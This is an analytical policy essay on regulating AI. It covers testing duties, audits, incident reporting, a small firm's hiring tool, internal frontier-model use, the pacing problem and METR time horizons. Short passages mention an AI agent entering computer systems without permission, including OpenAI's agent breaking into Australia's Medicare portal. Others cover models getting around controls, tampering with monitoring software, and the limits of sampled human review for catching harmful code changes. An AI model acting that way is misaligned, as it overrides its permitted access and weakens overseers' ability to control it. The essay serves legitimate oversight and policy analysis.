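The baseline requires the maker to set a pass mark but doesn't specify the mark. For most uses of AI, regulators have no figure comparable to the small-parts limit, though they could add one for a particular use once the files and incident reports supply enough evidence.

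Retesting a sample of products is cheap, but it deters faked tests only if the penalties are large. If a regulator retests a random 5% of products each year, a tool that stays on the market for three years has a 14% chance of being retested. If its maker saved €30,000 by faking the original tests, the expected penalty exceeds the saving only if the fine is above about €210,000. A regulator that wants to set lower fines has to retest more often.

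The list of reportable events also needs care because, according to *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025), no globally accepted standard defines an AI incident or specifies how to record one. A regulator could start with events that are easy to recognise, such as an injury, an agent entering a computer system without permission, or an error rate above the maker's stated limit. Air traffic services go further and log AI errors even when they don't lead to a safety incident, as *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes.

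One company must be responsible for the whole product because faults can arise from how components interact. Davis and colleagues note that aerospace has dedicated audits of how components and subsystems fit together, while expectations for such audits in AI remain underdeveloped. A language model and a database of applicants could each pass their own tests and still produce a biased ranking when combined.

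### What published proposals would require

The simplest published proposal is for governments to require safety tests for the largest AI models, as they do for new drugs. It appears in *It's time for limited, mandatory testing for AI*, a Financial Times opinion article featured by Stanford University's Freeman Spogli Institute.

*Towards an AI Accountability Policy* (Grabowicz, Byrne and colleagues, 2023) proposes a public registry that groups AI systems by use. Each high-risk system would have an "AI card" showing standard measures of its performance and fairness, so that people could compare it with its competitors. The maker would calculate these figures. A government office could check them with an automated audit, in which its computer sends the system test cases the maker hasn't seen and scores the answers. Full outside audits would be rare. The office would conduct them at random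 for large high-risk systems, or when it had evidence of wrongdoing.

The registry could reveal problems that a single audit misses. For example, if one bank's lending model relies on an applicant's postcode much more than other banks' models do, the office could investigate whether the postcode is standing in for race. Grabowicz and colleagues also expect makers to compete on these figures, as carmakers do on safety ratings. But this seems less likely for hiring tools, because the employer chooses the tool and the rejected applicant bears the harm.

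ARI's 2026 blueprint is much stricter, but covers only a handful of frontier developers. The government would set binding minimum standards for their safety frameworks in five areas: weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and autonomy, including loss of control. Government examiners would separately assess whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough.

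The safety margin that ARI's standards require could only stay the same or rise. This would stop companies from weakening their commitments under competitive pressure, but it could also preserve a useless test, since anyone who wanted to drop it would have to show that doing so doesn't reduce safety. The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) focus mainly on documentation in *Catastrophic Liability*. They want developers to record their risk assessments before training, any unexpected abilities that appear during it, and the reasons for their safety decisions. They argue that American courts could already penalise companies that fail to keep these records. In a 1932 case, a court held a tugboat's owner negligent for not carrying a working radio receiver, although most tugs didn't have one. A court might similarly treat a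 voluntary AI standard as reasonable practice even if few companies follow it.

A record showing that a developer knew of a danger and released the model anyway would help the people suing it, just as a bad bias audit can help a rejected applicant. Kierans and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they also claim that good records benefit everyone because careful companies would face less legal risk. To encourage companies to take part, they would cap liability for those that earn a federal safety certificate, as American law does for nuclear power. ARI argues instead that passing an examination should never protect a developer from lawsuits. A cap gives companies a reason to seek certification but leaves victims to bear any losses above it.

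ARI's threshold would cover developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The Great American AI Act, a House draft, would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to ArcaMax. ARI's threshold seems better because, like California's AB 1, it would cover a well-funded start-up with little revenue.

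Rules based on computing power or revenue could miss specialised models. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) proposes mandatory rules for advanced biological models, which might help someone design a new pathogen. Such models can need far less computing power than a chatbot. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set a separate threshold for them of 10²³ operations, a thousandth of ARI's figure. Neither measure is much use for deciding which hiring tools to regulate, and Grabowicz and colleagues would classify those by intended use.

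Some form of outside check now has wide support, and the remaining dispute is over whether government or private examiners should do it. OpenAI backs compulsory third-party reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, calls for a competitive market of private verifiers. ARI would start with government examiners and bring in private ones only after officials certified that there were enough of them. Developers' fees would then go through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. In the final phase, two verifiers would examine each area of risk, one chosen by the developer and one by the government. A large gap between their findings would prompt a review,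 much like the back-checks in Gujarat.

Like the Illinois law, the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are due to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026), but the agreement that set this deadline is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

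The proposals limit the government's power to block a model in different ways. Grabowicz and colleagues oppose licensing because it would mainly burden small and open-source developers. ARI wouldn't require approval for each release, but would let senior officials halt a model in an emergency. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Anthropic's draft, as Bot Mutiny describes it, would allow a block only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Officials may struggle to show that a danger is imminent before anyone has used the model.

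Grabowicz and colleagues focus on commercial systems, so their scheme would mostly not cover a model used only by its maker. ARI's duties apply equally to internal and external use. Kierans and colleagues warn that companies may give models wider permissions internally and use them to build later models, with less and less human oversight. The SAFE AI Act would let officials require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let officials ban fully automated AI research.

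### A small firm's hiring tool

Suppose a firm with eight employees uses another company's language model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and sells the tool to 40 retailers. The firm registers the tool under its own name. It states that the tool is for ranking applicants for shop work based on CVs in English, and that employers shouldn't use it for management jobs or to reject anyone automatically.

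Before testing the tool, the firm writes down its method and pass mark. It will divide the share of qualified women the tool shortlists by the share of qualified men, and the tool will pass if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for this ratio is at least 0.7. The firm first tests the tool on 400 qualified men and 400 qualified women. The tool shortlists 30% of the men and 24% of the women, a ratio of 0.8. But with so few people, the interval runs from about 0.64 to 1.01, so the tool fails. With 4,000 of each and the same rates, the interval would be 0.74 to 0.86 and the tool would pass. The firm may run a larger test, but its file must show both results.

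The file could be about 20 pages long, plus the test data. The baseline omits the full quality management system that the EU requires, which could cost more than such a firm earns in a year. When the supplier releases a new language model, the firm keeps using the old one until the new one has passed the same test. If the supplier withdraws the old version before then, the firm has to suspend the tool or find another model.

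An automated audit would be a cheap outside check. A regulator could send the tool 8,000 CVs that the firm has never seen, some of them identical except for the applicant's name. If processing a CV costs one cent, the audit would cost the firm $80. It would show whether the firm's published figures hold for other applicants, and whether a name changes the ranking. It wouldn't show how retailers use the ranking, so each retailer would also have to keep records of whom the tool ranked and whom it hired.

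If those records showed the ratio falling below 0.7 over three months, the firm would have to report this and tell its customers. The regulator could order the firm to fix the tool or switch it off. The firm runs the software on its own servers, so it could do either for all 40 retailers at once.

### A frontier model used first inside its own company

The baseline should count a model's first use for real work, inside or outside the company, as a release. If the duties began at the first sale, a developer that finished training a model in March, gave it to its researchers a week later and sold it in July could use it for four months before the duties applied.

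The developer would first register the model confidentially with the regulator. The statement of limits might allow the model to write code and run experiments, but not to change the company's monitoring software or send data outside its network. Testers would then try to get the model to break these limits, and would record how long they tried and which tools they used. Giving the model internet access later would count as a change even if its weights stayed the same, because the earlier tests assumed it had none.

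The company would also record how much of the model's work people check. Under ARI's blueprint, developers would report such figures to the government every quarter, along with the share of computing power they devote to autonomous research. Suppose the model makes 20,000 changes to the company's code in a week, ten of them harmful, and staff read a random 5%. Even if they recognise every harmful change they read, they have only about a 40% chance of finding at least one of the ten. Reporting "regular human review" would be accurate but much less informative than reporting the percentage.

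If the model got around a control, the developer would have to report it even if nobody was hurt. In October 2026 the federal AI task force told companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but the baseline would make this a legal duty, with a deadline and a list of events to report.

Random retests make sense for thousands of hiring tools, but a government could examine every one of the five or so frontier developers. Its examiners would need access to the model on the company's computers and the power to order the company to withdraw a permission or stop using the model. No accepted test shows whether a model would try to escape human control. The baseline wouldn't change that, but it would at least give a regulator a record of what the company tried before relying on the model.

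### Is the baseline too weak or too strict?

Critics could object that makers would still choose their own tests and pass marks. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the companies building frontier models also decide what counts as passing, whereas Boeing wouldn't be the only one to decide whether a flawed aircraft was ready to fly. Boeing is an awkward example, since its own employees did much of the checking on the 737 MAX. But the objection is still a good one, because a developer could meet the first six duties with an easy test and a generous limit.

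This weakness seems tolerable for a hiring tool, because a regulator that finds a bad tool can order a fix and courts can compensate the people it harmed. But if a model helps someone release a pathogen, no later correction could undo the harm, so the baseline is probably too weak for frontier models. Before anyone uses such a model, a regulator should also be able to judge whether the developer's tests and limits are adequate. In a letter to Senate leaders, ARI and other groups ask for more than the baseline on this point, describing binding government standards as part of the minimum they would accept.

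Opponents of regulation worry more about delay. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* cites beta blockers, a type of heart drug. The FDA approved the first one three years after it became available in Europe, then took another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure. According to the essay, experts estimate that delays with such drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. This is a serious argument against requiring approval, but companies wouldn't need approval under the baseline. They would be delayed only by tests, which careful companies already run.

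Officials could still turn the power to order corrections into an approval system by threatening to use it against every new model. The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models show how such a power can affect other companies' releases. A short time limit and a court hearing, as in ARI's blueprint, would make it harder to use the power this way.

The computer scientist Ion Stoica (2026) objects that regulators should look at what AI systems do in practice, not at what developers imagine they could do. He favours rules based on outcomes, with continuous evaluation. This suits systems whose mistakes are frequent, visible and reversible, and the duties to report incidents and retest products follow it. It works less well when the first bad outcome could be a catastrophe, and it fails for models with published weights, which developers can't correct.

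## Whether the duties can keep pace with development

A developer may release several AI models before legislators, standards committees, testers and inspectors finish their work. Legal scholars call this the pacing problem. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) cites Gary Marchant's 2011 chapter "The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law", from a book subtitled *The Pacing Problem*. Marchant's examples included robotics and biotechnology.

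The EU's AI Act fell behind AI development before it became law. According to Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023), the Commission's 2021 draft dealt only with systems built for specific purposes and didn't define general-purpose AI. ChatGPT then reached 100 million users in two months, and in the last weeks of negotiations the EU's institutions were still arguing about whether to include general-purpose models.

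### Four clocks

Passing a law is one source of delay. The AI Act took about three years from proposal to adoption. Legislators can move faster, and California's governor signed the state's frontier law about a year after vetoing a stricter one. But a law may not apply for some time after it is signed. The Illinois audit duty starts almost 18 months after the governor signed it.

Standards can take longer than laws because committees have to agree on the technical details. European standards bodies published their first standard for the AI Act 41 months after the Commission's request. The aviation committee that has worked on AI since 2019 still has only a draft.

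Assessing one product usually takes weeks or months. The median wait for AI medical devices was 142 days in 2025, and METR spent 78 days on its assessment of Anthropic. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that the organisation has limited capacity, so it may measure a new model some time after release or not at all.

Regulators also have to learn enough to question what a company tells them. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier* recommends that agencies hire AI engineers to work alongside their lawyers, and use AI for a first check of applications. Both of its writers work for the AI company Norm Ai, which may profit if agencies use AI this way, but the case for hiring engineers is hard to dispute. New York City's hiring-tool law had applied for 29 months when the state comptroller published a critical review, and the department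 responsible for the law was still promising to train its staff.

These delays can add up. Testers can't use a standard that nobody has written, and inspectors learn little from a law that doesn't yet apply.

### How fast AI is moving

METR's "time horizon" is the best-known measure of AI's speed. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gives the same tasks to an AI agent. It then fits a curve to the agent's chance of success, which falls as tasks get longer. In simplified form, the chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours is

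P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where b sets how steeply the curve falls and h is the 50% time horizon. METR defines this horizon as the task length at which it predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. It also publishes an 80% horizon, which is shorter. If b were 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of just under seven hours. The hours are always a person's working time, and the agent may finish much sooner.

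In March 2025, Kwa, West and colleagues estimated in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

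The increase from about one hour to 27 hours was nearly five doublings in 20 months. In that time, the European standards bodies published one standard for the AI Act.

| Work | Example | Time taken | Doublings at one every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a law | The EU AI Act, from proposal to adoption | About 3 years | 10 |
| Writing a standard | The first AI Act standard, from request to publication | 41 months | 11 |
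| Assessing one product | METR's assessment of Anthropic | 78 days | 0.7 |
| Assessing one product | Median FDA wait for an AI device, 2025 | 142 days | 1.3 |
| Building skill | New York City's hiring-tool law, until the comptroller's review | 29 months | 8 |

The last column applies the current rate to each period for comparison. It doesn't show what happened in those years, and the rate may not last. But it suggests that a duty has little chance of keeping up if each new generation of models requires a new law or standard, and a much better chance if each requires only a new assessment.

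### How far to trust the time horizon

The figures for 2025 and 2026 come from different sets of tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, so METR had to build longer ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The November update then added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

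The change of tasks could therefore account for some of the apparent growth, or it could have hidden some. At a steady 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would have grown 47-fold in 20 months, not 27-fold. Growth may have sped up during the period, or the new tasks may be harder for their length. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR staff member, argued after tests in February 2026 that agents would probably succeed more than half the time at 24-hour tasks by the end of the year. The November figure of 27 hours is only slightly above 24. The essay may have overestimated progress, or METR may have made its test harder.

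Difficulty also doesn't rise by the same amount with each tenfold increase in task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

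The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. With an error of that size, a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

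Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmark tasks are much tidier than real work. At 80% success, estimates derived from METR's chart were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if AI improved as fast on real work as on benchmarks, it would reach the same horizon only 18 months later. That delay wouldn't help a standards committee much. But Naam also finds that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, regulators have considerably more time than the chart suggests, at least for risks that depend on long and messy work.

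### Ways to make duties last or move faster

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies* recommends building periodic reviews and updates into the rules, because regulators know little about a technology when it first appears. It also warns that companies may find ways around a rule. Regulators can choose among several kinds of adaptable rule, each with its own drawbacks.

A rule about outcomes usually lasts longer than one about methods. Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, for example, makes as much sense for a neural network as for ordinary code. But its rule that every line of code must trace to a written requirement doesn't work for a network's weights. The Regulatory Review likewise argues that agencies can protect consumers and investors without keeping requirements that predate advanced AI.

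The drawback of an outcome rule is that it is vague. The AI Act's requirement of "appropriate" accuracy will probably still make sense in ten years, but a hiring company has to decide for itself what level is appropriate. An outcome rule is also little use when nobody can measure the outcome, which is the problem with applying the one-in-a-billion limit to neural networks.

Change-control plans speed up the assessment. The FDA has authorised them since 2020, so they have a longer record than most alternatives. But they rely on the maker to run the tests honestly, and they cover only changes that somebody foresaw.

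Some approvals already expire on a fixed date. The AI Act's certificates for listed uses, for example, last up to four years. At the current rate, the time horizon would double 13 times in that period. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit findings should lapse when an assumption behind them fails, which suits AI better than a fixed date.

For example, a regulator might approve a model with a time horizon of 25 hours, along with its future updates, on the assumption that a dangerous cyberattack requires a horizon of 100 hours. At the current rate, updated versions would reach 100 hours in two doublings, or about seven months. If METR's horizons were too short by a factor of 2.3, the true horizon would already be nearly 58 hours and would reach 100 in only about three months. The approval should therefore end when a new measurement, with an allowance for error, comes too close to 100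 hours, rather than after a set number of years.

No regulator has tried this on frontier models, so there is no direct evidence of how well it works. The company will normally be the first to know that an assumption has failed, and it has a reason not to report it. Its customers could also lose a product at short notice.

Regulators can also move faster by setting standards themselves. EASA's new draft of its AI guidance, published in June 2026, covers reinforcement learning, which the industry committee's first standard will leave out. New York's new office for frontier developers can add reporting requirements without a new law. But public bodies can be slow too. The European Commission was late with its own specifications for the AI Act.

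This route may also make rules less democratic. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed letting the Commission add whole new areas to the AI Act's high-risk list, which the final Act doesn't allow. A Verfassungsblog article favoured this power, which would have made it easier to cover a companion chatbot. The article concedes that such powers let the Commission act without active approval from elected bodies, though Parliament or the Council can object to a change or revoke the power.

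Automated testing is the fastest option once a test exists. A regulator's computer could send 8,000 CVs to every new version of a hiring tool overnight. Writing a good test is much slower. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. METR also needs people to complete long tasks so that it can time them. Having three experts attempt each of 30 tasks of 27 hours would take 2,430 hours, more than a year's work for one person. By then METR might need harder tasks to test the models. A fixed automated test also gives developers a clear target to train for.

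### Certification or continuous assessment

Continuous monitoring has attracted the strongest claims, because it could replace some pre-release testing. In *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, a Fortune commentary from May, Stoica (2026) argues that certifying AI in advance is the wrong focus, because a tester would have to anticipate every harmful task, every tool and every setting, including tools that didn't exist when the regulator issued the certificate. Stoica compares AI to people, whom the law mostly punishes for what they do rather than what they could do.

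Stoica is a computer science professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder and executive chairman of the companies Arena, Databricks and Anyscale. Arena publishes rankings of AI models, so it could benefit from rules that require continuous evaluation.

An agent that passes a test without internet access may behave quite differently once it has access. Monitoring can also lead to quick action, as when California barred Waymo from freeways within days of the latest incursions.

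The comparison with people supports advance testing more than the article's title suggests. Drivers and doctors need licences before they start, and Stoica accepts testing and certification as a baseline. The disagreement is therefore about what that baseline should allow regulators to do. If a model gives expert help with a biological weapon in a test, a regulator who followed the comparison strictly would wait for somebody to commit a crime. A human expert could give the same help, but the model could give it to thousands of people at once.

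Monitoring depends on the company keeping records and someone reviewing them. Stoica wants legal protection for companies that monitor in good faith, disclose incidents and fix problems quickly. That protection could encourage reporting, though it might also leave some victims without compensation. He adds that the burden of monitoring shouldn't favour established companies over start-ups.

### Slowing development instead

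Governments could also try to slow the technology down until the rules catch up. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers should improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed in November with principles for a federal law. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, lists the five parts, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

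- Companies would assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed outsiders would test models and could block releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
- Companies would wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
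- Companies couldn't train or deploy models above certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security.

The waiting period, the newest element, is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same work faster. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 for its own models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Anthropic's staff may still use a new model for safety and security work during those 14 days.

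How much a wait slows research depends on how long each model generation lasts. If a company builds a new model every 120 days, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most 12%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by 50% to 75%. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers would keep working with the older model. The length of the wait also matters for outside checking, since METR's 78-day assessment of Anthropic would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day or 14-day one.

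Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company is moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work. It has paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves its tools for detecting misuse. The company gives something up by taking these steps, so they are better evidence of its intentions than an essay, but it can reverse them at any time.

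In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate and wants development to stop. He assumes that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach a dangerous level of capability, in which case 14 days each would add at most 12 weeks. Amodei rejects a pause because he considers it infeasible and thinks authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Parekh reports that Amodei puts the American lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months. If American companies lost 60 to 90 days per generation and Chinese companies lost nothing, that lead would last between two and six generations. Amodei therefore also wants export controls and coordination with China.

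Others distrust the motives of those proposing a slowdown. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, as Axios reported in "AI leaders beg" (December 2026). A slowdown could help the leading companies by making it harder for rivals to overtake them, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted in September that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf nevertheless agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and mainly objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

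The charge is plausible but incomplete. The plan would exempt companies well behind the frontier, and the wait would delay Anthropic's own research. An official with the power to block Anthropic's training could also seriously harm the company. The risk of capture seems greater in details such as who sets the capability levels and who pays the evaluators. According to Karpf, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to the September essay. But *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic for the November proposals.

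### How quickly the effects arrive

Rules may not have to keep up with every improvement in AI if people are slow to use it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that how fast AI affects society will depend on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object to treating the status quo as a goal in itself and want more work on society's ability to withstand harm.

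They also see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. In their own evaluation, expert reviewers rejected research papers that AI agents had produced. This matters for the time horizon, whose most dramatic results come from checkable tasks.

The argument that slow adoption gives regulators time is convincing for a hospital or a personnel department. A hospital has to buy the software, connect it to its records and train its staff, and a regulator can ask for test results in the meantime. The argument is much weaker for harms that don't depend on an organisation adopting anything. OpenAI's agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal without Medicare having adopted it. A company can also give a new model to its own researchers within days. The duties for frontier models therefore have to work faster than those for hiring tools, even if both use the same underlying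 technology.

### Which duties age

Some duties in the baseline would survive several generations of AI better than others, but most would last much longer than the technical details they refer to.

| Duty | What ages slowly | What ages quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the product and firm | The register and the legally responsible company | The version number, which is easy to update |
| State the uses and limits | The duty to state them | The limits of a general model, whenever it gets new tools |
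| Test before release | Setting the pass mark first and recording every run | The tests and the pass marks |
| Keep a technical file | The duty to keep records and show them to inspectors | The test results in the file |
| Follow rules for changes | Retesting before significant updates | The list of changes the maker foresaw |
| Report incidents | Deadlines and the duty to tell those affected | Narrow lists of what counts as an incident |
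| Accept an outside check | The right of access and the rules on who pays | The testers' skills and tools |
| Obey orders to correct | The power to restrict or withdraw a product | Technical instructions on how to do it |

Tests go out of date faster than documentation or audit requirements. METR's original tasks became too short for newer models within about a year, and if a law had named them, developers would now have to run tests from which regulators learn very little. Legislators should therefore put the duty to test in the law and leave the choice of test to a body that can change it within weeks. That body needs enough skilled staff, or it will keep approving models based on outdated tests.

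A legal definition can also go out of date quickly. California's definition of a critical safety incident had applied for less than a year when AB 1 proposed to widen it. A definition such as "entered a computer system without permission" would probably have lasted longer than one that depends on deaths or a large rise in catastrophic risk, because anyone can recognise the event whatever kind of model caused it.

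Computing thresholds have the same weakness. If developers halved the computation needed for a given capability every year, a model that took 4 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025 could be matched in 2027 with 10²⁶, which would not exceed California's threshold. A regulator could lower the threshold every year, but that would gradually bring in more and smaller companies, including some whose models pose little danger. Adding a capability test would help exclude those models, but the test would need regular updates too.
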